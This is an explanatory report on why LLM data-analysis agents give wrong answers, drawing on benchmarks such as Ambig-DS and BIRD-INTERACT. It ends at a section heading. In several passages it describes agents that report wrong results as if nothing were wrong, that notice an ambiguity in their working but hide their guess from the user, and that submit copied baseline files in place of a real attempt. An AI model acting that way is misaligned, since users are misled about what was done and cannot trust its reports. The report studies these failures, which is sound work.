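# Clarifying questions, step-by-step instructions and restricted tools for LLM data-analysis agents

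## What is an LLM data-analysis agent, and why does it give wrong answers?

An LLM data-analysis agent is a large language model (LLM) that answers plain-language questions about a dataset or database. It runs queries, code or other tools, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Companies deploy such agents so that staff who cannot program can get answers from the company's data. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million interactive queries a month, and that thousands of OpenAI employees use an internal agent that covers 70,000 datasets.

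LLM data-analysis agents give many wrong answers. The narrowest version of their task is text-to-SQL, which means translating one question into one query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On Spider, a well-known text-to-SQL test, the top systems score 91.2%. Ma and colleagues built a harder test, the Data Agent Benchmark, with 104 questions that each span several databases. The best of three frontier agents scored 57% on a single attempt. *Argo-Bench* (2026) suggests that scores on easier tests are misleading because one business event in a company's data warehouse may involve ten or more tables, and SQL cannot express many of the most valuable tasks.

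People who build these agents commonly propose three remedies. The agent can ask the user a clarifying question before it settles on one interpretation of the request. It can follow step-by-step instructions, or it can use restricted tools, which are a fixed set of predefined operations, instead of writing its own code. Which of these could help depends on what caused the wrong answer.

### The loop and its interfaces

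A question from the Data Agent Benchmark shows how the loop works. The user wants a list of English-language literature and fiction books with an average review rating of exactly 5.0. The agent inspects the data and finds book information in one database and reviews in another. No column gives the language, because the test's builders moved it into a free-text field, so the agent writes a query to extract it. When the agent then tries to match books to reviews, it finds that the same book's ID starts with "bid" in one database and "bref" in the other. It revises its code to remove the prefixes, joins the tables again, averages the ratings and answers.

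The number of turns varies a lot between agents. On this test, GPT-5.5 averaged about 13 tool calls per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 30, and 159 on its hardest question. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 systems and found that agents also differ in how they plan. Some follow a fixed pipeline from cleaning to evaluation, while others revise the plan as results come in.

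An agent can act on data through three interfaces. It can write SQL, or it can write general code, usually Python, which handles things SQL does badly, such as parsing text or fitting a model. An agent that may write and run any SQL or code has free code execution. The third interface is a set of predefined tools, which are functions that a programmer wrote in advance, so the agent only picks one and fills in the arguments. Real systems mix all three. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) lists the tools of two enterprise agents that analyse supply-chain forecasts. Both can write SQL and have a calculator and a function that resolves date ranges, and one also has a code interpreter. With a date function, tested code can define "last quarter" so that the model doesn't have to guess what it means.

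### One request, four correct-looking answers

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent on 15 November 2026: "How much did sales grow last quarter?" The company is invented, its financial year starts in February, and its database holds these figures in thousands of dollars:

| Period | Gross sales | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 (total) | 440 | 15 |
| April 2026 | 160 | 5 |
| May 2026 | 170 | 5 |
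| June 2026 | 170 | 10 |
| July 2026 | 170 | 10 |
| August 2026 | 180 | 20 |
| September 2026 | 200 | 40 |
| October 2026 | 140 | 10 |

The agent has to settle which quarter is the last one, what to compare it with, and whether refunds count against sales.

| Reading | Computation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter (July–September) against the quarter before | 500 → 550 | +10% |
| Calendar quarter against the same quarter a year earlier | 440 → 550 | +25% |
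| Calendar quarter against the quarter before, after refunds | 480 → 480 | 0% |
| Financial quarter (August–October) against the quarter before | 510 → 520 | +2% |

Other combinations give different results. For example, combining the financial quarter with refunds gives a 7% fall in sales. All of these queries run without errors, and their arithmetic is correct. An agent revises its work when a result looks broken, and none of these results do, so the loop doesn't catch the mistake.

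An agent can also give a wrong answer that looks right when the request, unlike the sales manager's, is clear. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a hypothetical analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue from active customers last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The agent may total the revenue instead of averaging it, or include the trial accounts, and still confidently name a region.

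### Four kinds of failure

**Ambiguous requests.** A request is ambiguous if it still has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers after the agent has inspected the data. *ABISS* (2026), a test of text-to-SQL systems, defines this formally. Given background knowledge K, a question q about a database D is ambiguous if at least two queries answer it correctly but are non-equivalent, meaning that they return different results on at least one possible state of the database. For example, if K contains a finance handbook that defines sales as net of refunds, this rules out several readings of the manager's request, and nobody has to ask the manager about them.

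Test sets contain many such cases. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) identifies 44 of them in BIRD, another widely used text-to-SQL test. One question is about "Fresno schools", but Fresno is both a city and a county. The model was marked wrong for using the city because the reference answer uses the county.

A system can fill some gaps in a request without asking the user. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) divides queries by whether a system can reasonably fill the gaps itself. A *cooperative* query gives enough information to reach at least one valid interpretation, either directly or by inference. Some inferences follow convention, such as taking "the highest mountain" to mean the highest in the world. Others require the system to make choices. To answer "What is the average summer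 temperature in Copenhagen?", it must choose the years, the months that count as summer, and whether to use the mean or median. An *uncooperative* query doesn't give enough information to reach a valid interpretation. For example, "What is the average temperature?" names no place, and no convention supplies one. A query counts as unambiguous only if it is cooperative and leaves the system no choices like those in the Copenhagen example.

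Under this scheme the sales question is probably cooperative, since the options are few and well defined. Yet the answer ranges from a fall of 7% to a rise of 25%, depending on which option the agent chooses. Even when an agent can resolve a request by inference, it can still be unsafe to do so without telling the user, and Gomm and colleagues want systems to disclose the choices they make.

They then sampled up to 500 queries from each of 15 existing test sets and classified them with GPT-5. Few queries were unambiguous, especially in sets built for complex analysis, such as DA-Code and DA-Eval. Many queries described the procedure well enough but didn't specify which data to apply it to. Since these test sets mostly accept a single reference answer, an agent may score low because it made errors in the analysis or only because it interpreted the question differently.

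The exact share is less certain than the direction of the finding. The classifier was told to assume a researcher with access to every table in the world, whereas someone querying a known company database has already narrowed the choice of tables. An expert checked 148 of the labels, and Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the expert corrected the model's output instead of labelling without seeing it, which tends to raise agreement.

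Agents rarely make the disclosure that Gomm and colleagues ask for. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) gave models ambiguous questions and an unambiguous version for each interpretation. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version correctly, it returned all the interpretations for only 12–28% of the ambiguous questions.

**Missing business knowledge.** Sometimes a request has only one correct interpretation within the company, but the agent doesn't know the rule that determines it. Ma and colleagues interviewed six enterprises that build data agents and found four recurring difficulties, one of which was needing expertise that the data cannot supply. In their benchmark, 62% of the questions require such expertise. For instance, an analyst knows to compute a stock's volatility from adjusted closing prices, because splits and dividends distort the raw ones.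 *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Raghavan, 2026) lists business examples, such as an agent picking a table that is not the official source or missing a filter that a business rule requires. A clarifying question helps only if the user knows the rule, and the people who most need a data agent often don't.

Giving an agent the knowledge in writing does not guarantee correct answers either. Ma and colleagues tested agents with and without a file of hints about quirks in the data and domain definitions. Removing the file changed accuracy by at most four percentage points, and two of the three agents scored slightly higher without it. In one case, an agent had the correct answer but changed it to a wrong one after reading a hint about corrupted identifiers that applied to other questions.

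**Errors in long chains of steps.** If an agent gets each of 30 steps right 98% of the time and repairs nothing, it will get the whole chain right only about 55% of the time. Real agents catch some of their errors, so this is a rough guide, but it shows why small errors matter much more in an analysis than in a single query.

*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested at which stage agents fail. Its benchmark has 57 data-analysis tasks built from messy datasets on GitHub and Kaggle, most of them CSV files. The agent has to explore and clean the data according to written rules before it can compute anything, and it may take up to 100 rounds. Each model attempted each task three times. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 39.8% of runs, GPT-5 in 39.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.3%. The main bottleneck was data wrangling, which means exploring, validating and repairing data before analysis.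 More runs failed at that stage than during the analysis.

In one failed run, an agent was asked to clean a dataset on medical doctors by country and count the remaining rows. It did not look closely enough at the data, misread the cleaning rules and removed every row with a missing value. One intermediate table had zero rows, and the final answer was wrong. Misreading instructions like this was the largest category of data-analysis failure, at 27.0%.

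These models are at least a generation behind the current ones, so the success rates are out of date. The result about wrangling also partly reflects Xi and colleagues' decision to look for datasets that were hard to clean. But the Data Agent Benchmark found a similar pattern with newer models. Faulty implementation caused 57% of its wrong answers, a bad plan 31%, and choosing the wrong data only 11%. A second LLM judge put implementation and planning nearly level, so the order of those two is uncertain. Much of the faulty implementation was faulty wrangling. In one case an agent searched a text field for "MALE", which also matched "FEMALE", and mislabelled the patients' gender.

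**The same agent can give different answers to the same question.** Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick and asked for a regression of the reappointment rate on the number of appointments. They ran every combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, but results sometimes differed even when it was set to zero. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign. Most runs showed no significant relationship, as the human analyst had found, but a few would have supported the opposite conclusion.

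The runs differed mainly during data preparation, in how they sorted records, broke ties and handled missing values. The instructions didn't specify these choices, so some of the variation came from different interpretations of ambiguous instructions. The models wrote their scripts without seeing any output, and an agent that can inspect its own results might do better.

The remedies reach these failures unevenly:

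| Failure | What would have helped the sales manager | Remedy that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Saying which comparison they wanted | A clarifying question, or an answer that states the chosen reading |
| Missing business knowledge | The finance team's rule on refunds | Instructions that contain the rule, or a semantic layer (a maintained set of metric definitions between the agent and the raw tables) |
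| Errors in a long chain | A check that no month went missing in a join | Step-by-step instructions with checks, or restricted tools that remove steps |
| Variation between runs | The same date rule every time | Restricted tools or fixed instructions; a clarifying question where the variation comes from an open choice |

Asking the user a clarifying question won't fix a bad join. If a manager asks for "growth" without specifying which kind, the agent can still calculate the wrong one, even with a perfectly tested growth function.

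### Accuracy, repeatability and silent error

"Reliable" covers at least three separate things. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that match the correct one. *Repeatability* is how closely repeated runs of the same request on the same data agree. A *silent error* is a wrong result that the agent presents as if nothing had gone wrong.

Accuracy scores are only as reliable as the reference answers, and they can also overstate how well an agent works, because a flawed query sometimes returns the right result. Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and compared its queries with the reference queries. When the model wrote SQL directly, it got 20 answers right, but 11 of those came from a computation that failed their checks, for example because of a wrong filter or grouping. The sample is small, and Ma and colleagues cite an annotation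 error rate of 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the reference queries.

Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in how consistently they solve the same task. In *AgentGym2*, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in almost the same number of data-analysis runs, 67 and 68 out of 171. GPT-5 solved more of the 57 tasks at least once, 34 compared with Claude's 29. But Claude was more consistent on the tasks it solved, succeeding in 68 of 87 runs, compared with 67 of 102 for GPT-5.

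The fullest measurement of repeatability in exploratory analysis comes from Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*. They simulated a supply chain in which goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to stores and customers. Some producers deliver bad batches that aren't labeled in the data, so the agent has to trace falling demand back through the deliveries to identify the supplier-product pairs responsible. Its answer is scored with the Jaccard index, which is the number of pairs in both the agent's list and the true list divided by the number in at least one of them. If there are four true pairs and the agent names four, three of them correct, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

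Fifteen model configurations each made five runs under four conditions, 300 runs in total. The conditions were a reference version, one with redundant summary tables, one with an unambiguous prompt and one with a weaker signal in the data. The overall mean score was 0.356. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting stood well clear of the rest with 0.875. To express repeatability, Łabędzki and colleagues used the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and combined the two into one figure:

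utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

They computed this for each condition and averaged the results. GPT-5.4 had a utility of 0.695. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting had the second-best mean, 0.650, but its CV of 0.37 reduced its utility to 0.282. That put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged only 0.499 but varied less (CV 0.26, utility 0.353). The constants in the formula come from prospect theory, a model of how people weigh losses, and other constants could change the ranking. The spread is also a rough estimate because each cell had only five runs.

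The effect of the unambiguous prompt matters more for choosing a remedy. The mean score with it was 0.394, compared with 0.409 with the short reference prompt, a difference well within chance. Several runs reached a perfect score, so the task was solvable as stated. Most configurations did not find a workable strategy every time, and a clearer request did not help them do so on average.

Newer models still reach different conclusions when a run is repeated. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) ran agents three times on each of 20 data samples that contained no real effect. All three conclusions matched for 80% of the samples with Opus, 85% with Sol and 70% with Terra, compared with 45% for the small open model Qwen3-32B. Which parts of a run vary may matter as much as how often they vary. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of tool-calling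 agents in general, repeated runs mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a consistency of 0.87) but filled in the arguments less consistently (0.69). Those differences did no measurable harm to task success in that study. In data analysis, however, an argument may be a date range or a filter, and a different date range can change the answer, as the sales table shows.

Cui and Alexander conclude that anyone using an LLM for analysis should run it several times and check how much the results vary. This catches instability, but not a misreading that the agent repeats every time, such as taking "last quarter" to mean July to September. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared the wrong fixes that coding agents produced over five runs of the same task and found them nearly identical.

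Silent errors are common even in agents that check their own work. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs by DS-STAR, an agent that verifies its plan at each round. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent returned a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. One task was to place two top-five rankings side by side, but the agent merged them without specifying which rows matched and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. Unflagged misframing is a silent error in which the agent returns a valid-looking result for a plausible but unintended reading of the question, without warning the user. It is the hardest silent error to spot because the computation itself contains no mistake.

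Yan and colleagues also built a system that checks each operation against what the agent has seen of the data. Wrong transformations, such as that merge, fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%. Wrong choices of scope or selection fell only slightly, from 17.6% to 15.6%.

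## How much accuracy does one clarifying question recover?

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks, then let them ask one clarifying question about each ambiguous version. When the agents didn't know what to predict, asking recovered between 60% and 89% of the accuracy lost to ambiguity. But the agents were much worse at judging whether they needed to ask.

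### How the test works

The tasks are machine-learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle. An agent gets a description and a table of past cases, trains a model and submits predictions for new cases. It needs to know the *target* (the column to predict) and the *metric* (the formula that scores the predictions).

Stoisser and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk made ambiguous copies of tasks that had a clear target and metric. In 51 tasks from DSBench, a test of modelling on tables, they obscured the target. In 61 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions, they kept the target and data but replaced the metric with a vague phrase about "a standard evaluation procedure". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the edits. Human reviewers, with help from LLMs, kept a task only if it had at least two reasonable interpretations and the choice between them would change what a competent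 analyst would do.

Each agent worked under three conditions. In the *full* condition, it got the original task. In the *ambiguous* condition, it got the edited copy and could not ask questions. In the *ask* condition, it got the edited copy and, before modelling, could look through the data and write one question of up to 50 words, or write NONE to continue without asking. The original scoring program graded every submission, so the correct interpretation was always the one from the original task.

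The agents put their questions to a clarification oracle, a test device that always answers relevant questions truthfully. The oracle was another model, Claude Haiku 4.6, which had the hidden details of the task and instructions to answer only what the agent literally asked. For example, it named the column to predict if the agent asked for it, but answered a question about how to group the rows with information about grouping alone. It gave a fixed refusal to requests for modelling advice. Using an oracle prevents the effects of a missing or badly chosen question from being confused with those of an unhelpful user.

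### Making the bike-sharing task ambiguous

One DSBench task is to forecast hourly bike rentals. The original description asks for the "count", and the training table has a column with that name. In the ambiguous copy, the description asks for a "value", the count column is called val_1, and a second column, val_2, could also be the target. The other columns, such as temperature and humidity, have coded names. Neither val_1 nor val_2 appears in the table of new cases, so the agent can't use that table to tell which one to predict.

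The second candidate is a decoy, and it had to be as believable as the real target. Stoisser and colleagues started with the columns that had the weakest correlation with the real target, standardised them and added them up, which gave each row a single score. They then sorted the rows by this score and handed out the real target's values in order, with the smallest value going to the lowest-scoring row. Here is the procedure for five invented hours:

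| Hour | Real rentals | Score from weakly related columns | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.1 | 85 |
| 2 | 85 | −1.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 240 | 0.9 | 160 |
| 4 | 31 | 1.7 | 240 |
| 5 | 160 | −0.4 | 31 |

Both columns contain the same five numbers, so they have the same average, range and histogram, but the numbers are in almost unrelated orders. The last step was to add noise until a standard model could predict the decoy about as well as the real target. This was meant to stop an agent from finding the real target by checking which column is easier to learn. The two columns' predictability scores differed by at most 0.10 in 44 of the 51 tasks, and by more in the other seven, up to about 0.30.

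Two columns in the bike-sharing data could each have been the prediction target. Gemini 3 Flash instead assumed they were the numbers of casual and registered riders, which are columns in the original dataset, and added them, though nothing in the files supported this. It trained a model on the sum and submitted a valid file, but its score fell from 0.937 on the full task to 0.692. The drop was probably this small only because the sum included the real target. When the agent could ask a clarifying question, it learned which column to predict and scored 0.937 again.

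### What the answers were worth

Scores run from 0 to 1, and a run without a valid submission scores 0. The share of the loss that asking recovers is:

(ask − ambiguous) / (full − ambiguous)

For GPT-5.4 on target tasks, one clarifying question recovers (0.52 − 0.32) / (0.61 − 0.32), or about 69%, of the lost accuracy. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which the agent submitted valid predictions for the wrong target.

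| Agent, target tasks | Full | Ambiguous | Ask | Loss recovered | Wrong target, ambiguous → ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 89% | 43% → 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 83% | 59% → 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 73% | 39% → 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 69% | 63% → 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 60% | 47% → 18% |

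The drop and the recovery are statistically significant for all five agents, but the exact shares recovered are uncertain. With 51 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's recovery of 0.20 runs from 0.11 to 0.29, so the ranking of the agents by share recovered is not very reliable.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano recovered the least accuracy, and the last column suggests why. When the prompt simply allowed a question, they asked one on 94% and 100% of the ambiguous target tasks, respectively, yet still predicted the wrong target in 24% and 18% of runs. In many of those runs, the agent must have asked about something else or failed to use the answer. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with details removed, also links failure to poor questions. Across all the models it tested, a judge model flagged under-clarification in 26% of the runs with questions and 48% of the failed ones.

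Accuracy fell less when the metric was missing than when the target was missing. The table's last two columns show how often the agent optimised for the wrong metric and how often it made no real attempt, for example by submitting a copied baseline file or the same prediction for every row.

| Agent, metric tasks | Full | Ambiguous | Ask | Wrong metric, ambiguous → ask | No real attempt, ambiguous → ask |
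|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 5% → 0% | 11% → 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 18% → 0% | 21% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 13% → 3% | 33% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 11% → 0% | 8% → 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 13% → 0% | 49% → 46% |

Asking one clarifying question recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost accuracy. However, most of the losses were only 0.04, and percentages of a loss that small are very rough when the figures are given to two decimal places.

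One of these tasks is to predict which requests for free pizza on an online forum will succeed. The metric, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a submission ranks successful requests above unsuccessful ones, so the best submission is a probability for each request. When it wasn't told the metric, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted yes-or-no predictions, which lose most of the ranking. It scored 0.589 on the full task, 0.340 on the ambiguous version and 0.609 on the ambiguous version after asking a clarifying question.

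Stoisser and colleagues count runs in which the agent made no real attempt as silent failures caused by ambiguity, which brings the total to between 16% and 62% of ambiguous metric runs. That cause is doubtful for most of the agents. If the missing metric had caused these failures, they should have become less common once the agent had the metric, but they became much less common only for Claude Haiku 4.5.

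### Did the agents notice the ambiguity?

In 39% to 63% of the runs with an ambiguous target, the agent chose the wrong target without flagging it. These runs scored 0.13 to 0.17 on average, while runs that happened to pick the intended target averaged 0.70 to 0.85.

The test's design partly explains the high rate of wrong targets. The agents had nobody to ask and were instructed to produce a file. An agent that picks one of two indistinguishable columns will be wrong about half the time. GPT-5.4 did worse, choosing a wrong target in 63% of its runs and the right one in 27%. One possible reason is that agents also invented targets, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the bikes.

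The agents were free to tell the user that they had guessed, but they rarely did. Stoisser and colleagues had an LLM judge read each run's working and final answer separately. On target tasks, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%. The two smallest models almost never did. In the final answer, GPT-5.4 presented its choice as an assumption that the user could overrule in 4% of runs, and the other four agents never did.

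"Unflagged" is a strict label, though. Every agent except Claude Haiku 4.5 named its chosen target in at least half of its runs, without mentioning an alternative, so a careful reader could have caught some of those errors. But on metric tasks, four of the five agents showed no sign in their working that anything was missing, and Gemini 3 Flash gave only a vague hint in 9% of runs.

The agents often noticed the problem on target tasks but didn't report it, so a better reporting habit would help there. They mostly missed the problem on metric tasks, and so couldn't ask about it.

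### When the agents chose to ask

An agent with good ask calibration asks when a request is ambiguous and refrains when it is clear. Stoisser and colleagues tested this by letting the agent ask a question on both the ambiguous and clear versions of each task, under two instructions. The permissive instruction let the agent ask one question or write NONE. The conservative one told it to ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the description and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each table cell gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, then the percentage of clear tasks, so a perfect score is 100 / 0.

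| Agent | Targets, permissive | Targets, conservative | Metrics, permissive | Metrics, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |

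With the permissive instruction, most agents asked a question almost regardless of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked every time, so its asking did not indicate whether a task was ambiguous. Few of the questions on clear tasks were about a real gap in the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about style in 88% of its runs on clear target tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash asked for something outside the oracle's scope, such as modelling guidance, in 85% of its runs on clear metric tasks.

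Under the conservative instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on target tasks, asking a question on about 94% of the ambiguous versions and none of the clear ones. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well. On metric tasks, the other four agents almost never asked under the same instruction. GPT-5.4 never did, and neither did GPT-5.4 Nano when the metric was missing. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did reasonably well on both kinds of task.

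The agents had some reason not to ask about metrics. Two unlabelled columns are a visible obstacle, but an agent can assume a common metric when none is given, and the conservative instruction told it not to ask about anything it could infer. When it couldn't ask, GPT-5.4 still optimised for the intended metric in 72% of runs, compared with 79% when it could, but having to guess lowered its average score from 0.26 to 0.22.

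Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests are ambiguous and that the agent behaves as it did on target tasks. With the permissive instruction, GPT-5.4 would ask about 71 questions, 52 of them about clear requests. With the conservative instruction, it would ask about 10 questions but would not ask about 13 of the 20 ambiguous requests. If each question helped as much as in the main experiment, the share of the loss it recovers would fall from 69% to about 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the conservative instruction would ask about 19 questions, all about ambiguous requests.

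### Is the test too kind to clarifying questions?

Unlike a real user, the oracle is always available, knows the answer and never misremembers. Stoisser and colleagues therefore treat the recovery as an upper bound, not a forecast for deployment. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test in which language models play the users of computer-use agents, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. On the other hand, allowing more than one question might have increased the recovery, because a follow-up could have rescued some of the runs in which the first question missed the point.

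An oracle, or simulated user, can also reveal more than a real user would. Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) call this *oracle leakage* in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*. In their text-to-SQL tests, the share of success attributable to leaked information rose by up to 10.4 percentage points when the model that wrote the oracle's replies could also read the correct query. They also showed the asking model an unrelated request, so that its questions could match the real ambiguities only by luck. On one dataset, an oracle built on Gemma-3-27B still counted 71% of them as resolved, compared with 10% for an oracle built on Qwen3-14B.

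The Ambig-DS oracle could also see the answer, but leakage probably doesn't explain much of the recovery. GPT-5.4 still chose the wrong target in 24% of runs, which would be unlikely if the oracle had regularly revealed the target in reply to irrelevant questions. Replacing the oracle with GPT-5.4 changed Claude Haiku 4.5's recovery on target tasks only from 0.20 to 0.18. Leakage can also be rare. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a test on short factual questions, simulated users told not to reveal the reference answer revealed it in 0.7% of replies.

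The renamed columns are a bigger problem for applying the result. Stoisser and colleagues tried to identify the real target without asking, using statistics, trained models and LLMs that reasoned about the data. The best method was right on 63% of the 51 tasks, which is not clearly better than chance. This keeps the experiment clean, because only the oracle's answer can identify the target. But company data usually comes with meaningful column names, documentation and old queries, and a question is less useful when the agent can find the answer another way.

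The decoys in Ambig-DS also make a wrong choice unusually damaging. In the median task, the correlation between the decoy and the real target was only 0.02, so a model trained on the decoy learned almost nothing about the real target. In practice, alternative targets tend to be more closely related. Gross and net sales, for example, usually rise and fall together, so a forecast of the wrong one is still partly useful. The accuracy lost in Ambig-DS, and therefore the accuracy recovered by asking, is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary mix-up of this kind.

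The ambiguous copies of the target tasks also hide the names of all the other columns, and the oracle's answer about the target doesn't restore them. An agent might therefore score lower than it does on the full tasks even when it knows what to predict. This flaw could have made asking look less useful than it is, but the effect seems to be small. In the ask condition, Gemini 3 Flash found the intended target in 96% of runs, and those runs averaged 0.63, the same as its score on the full tasks.

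### Other tests and newer models

No one seems to have published a re-run of Ambig-DS on newer models. The closest repeat of its three-way comparison is the text-to-SQL study by Ghoroghchian and colleagues, which used small open models. On their main dataset, the system wrote a correct query for 26.3% of requests without asking, 66.7% after asking, and 86.2% when it received every missing detail. Asking therefore recovered about 67% of the accuracy lost to missing details, close to GPT-5.4's 69% in Ambig-DS, although this system could ask several questions. Clarification made little difference on one of their six datasets, because its queries were so complex that the system usually failed even with every detail.

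Agents recover much less of the lost accuracy when a request has several gaps. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid three to five pieces of information in each task, and an agent needed all of them to pass. On text-to-SQL tasks with three attempts, GPT-5.4 passed 86.0% with full information but only 17.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 88.7% to 35.3%. Agents could almost never pass without asking, so GPT-5.4 recovered at most about 20% of the loss and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 40%, compared with 69% and 73% on the target tasks in Ambig-DS.

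Part of the reason is that misses compound when a task has several gaps, just as errors do over a long chain of steps. Timing also matters, because many gaps only become apparent during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The Ambig-DS agents could look at the data before using their one question, but they could not have asked about a gap they found afterward.

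Models released since Ambig-DS still rarely ask for clarification when left to decide for themselves. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 models on 48 general computer tasks with partly missing or vague instructions. Under three of the four harnesses (the software that runs the model and its tools), agents asked for clarification in only 8.5–10.7% of runs. Nobody answered their questions, so the researchers estimated the value of asking by substituting the same agent's results on the complete task. When the goal was vague, success fell from 76.5% to 25.0%, and answers would have raised it to an estimated 31.6%, recovering about 13% of the loss. When the goal was missing, answers would have recovered about 38% of the loss.

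*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) removed a rule or a comparison from the descriptions of simulated science tasks and let GPT-5.6 Sol ask for the missing part. The model failed 62 episodes that it had completed with the full description, and in 59 of them it asked nothing. Newer models do somewhat better in *PersonaCUABench*, where GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of its runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. But only 24% of all the questions in that test were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

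These tests used general agents, and data analysis may differ. The best evidence on newer models in data work comes from *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT-6 models with a prompt to state any important assumption that the request left open and to write queries for the other interpretations. This addresses the objection that the agents in Ambig-DS were not invited to speak up. The models mentioned the open choice for 38–70% of 204 ambiguous requests, far above the 0–4% of Ambig-DS answers that invited the user to overrule the agent's choice. That still leaves many users unaware that there was a choice. False alarms were rare, as no model called a choice open more than once in 204 responses when the wording settled it.

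## Do agents resolve ambiguity well in longer conversations about data?

Ambig-DS hid one detail in each task and allowed one question about it. Real requests often have several gaps, some of which appear only after the first answer, and people tend to make follow-up requests. The fullest test of such conversations is BIRD-INTERACT, a text-to-SQL benchmark of 600 two-part tasks. The best of seven models from 2025 completed 17% of them, and a review of failed tasks found that the models mostly asked too little. Results were more encouraging in a 2026 test, where models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to ambiguity when the request had a single gap and the user answered helpfully.

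### How BIRD-INTERACT creates gaps

In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with clear requests whose correct queries were known, then had twelve trained annotators remove information. The annotators made some requests vague, for example by asking for "elderly people" without an age limit. In others they dropped an output detail, such as the number of decimal places. They also deleted entries from the knowledge base, a set of linked definitions that the agent can consult, and used existing flaws in the databases, such as missing values, to create ambiguity. The average task has about four ambiguities.

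An agent may need to ask a second question when a definition has been deleted from the knowledge base. In one task, the user asks which artifacts need urgent care. If the agent asks what that means, the user says to rank them by a score named AVS. The agent then finds no entry for AVS in the knowledge base, so it has to ask the user about that too. It could not have known to ask this before the user answered the first question.

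The annotators linked each ambiguity to the part of the correct query that resolves it. For example, the condition that age is above 80 defines who counts as elderly. They also had to check that the task was unsolvable without the missing details and that an expert given those details could rebuild the exact query. Ten database experts later reviewed 300 items and accepted 95.3% of the ambiguity annotations.

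If the agent solves the first request, the user makes a second one that builds on it. For example, after having the agent create a table of employees with high salaries, the user might ask for only the engineers in that table. If the agent fails the first request, the task ends.

### The simulated user and the question budget

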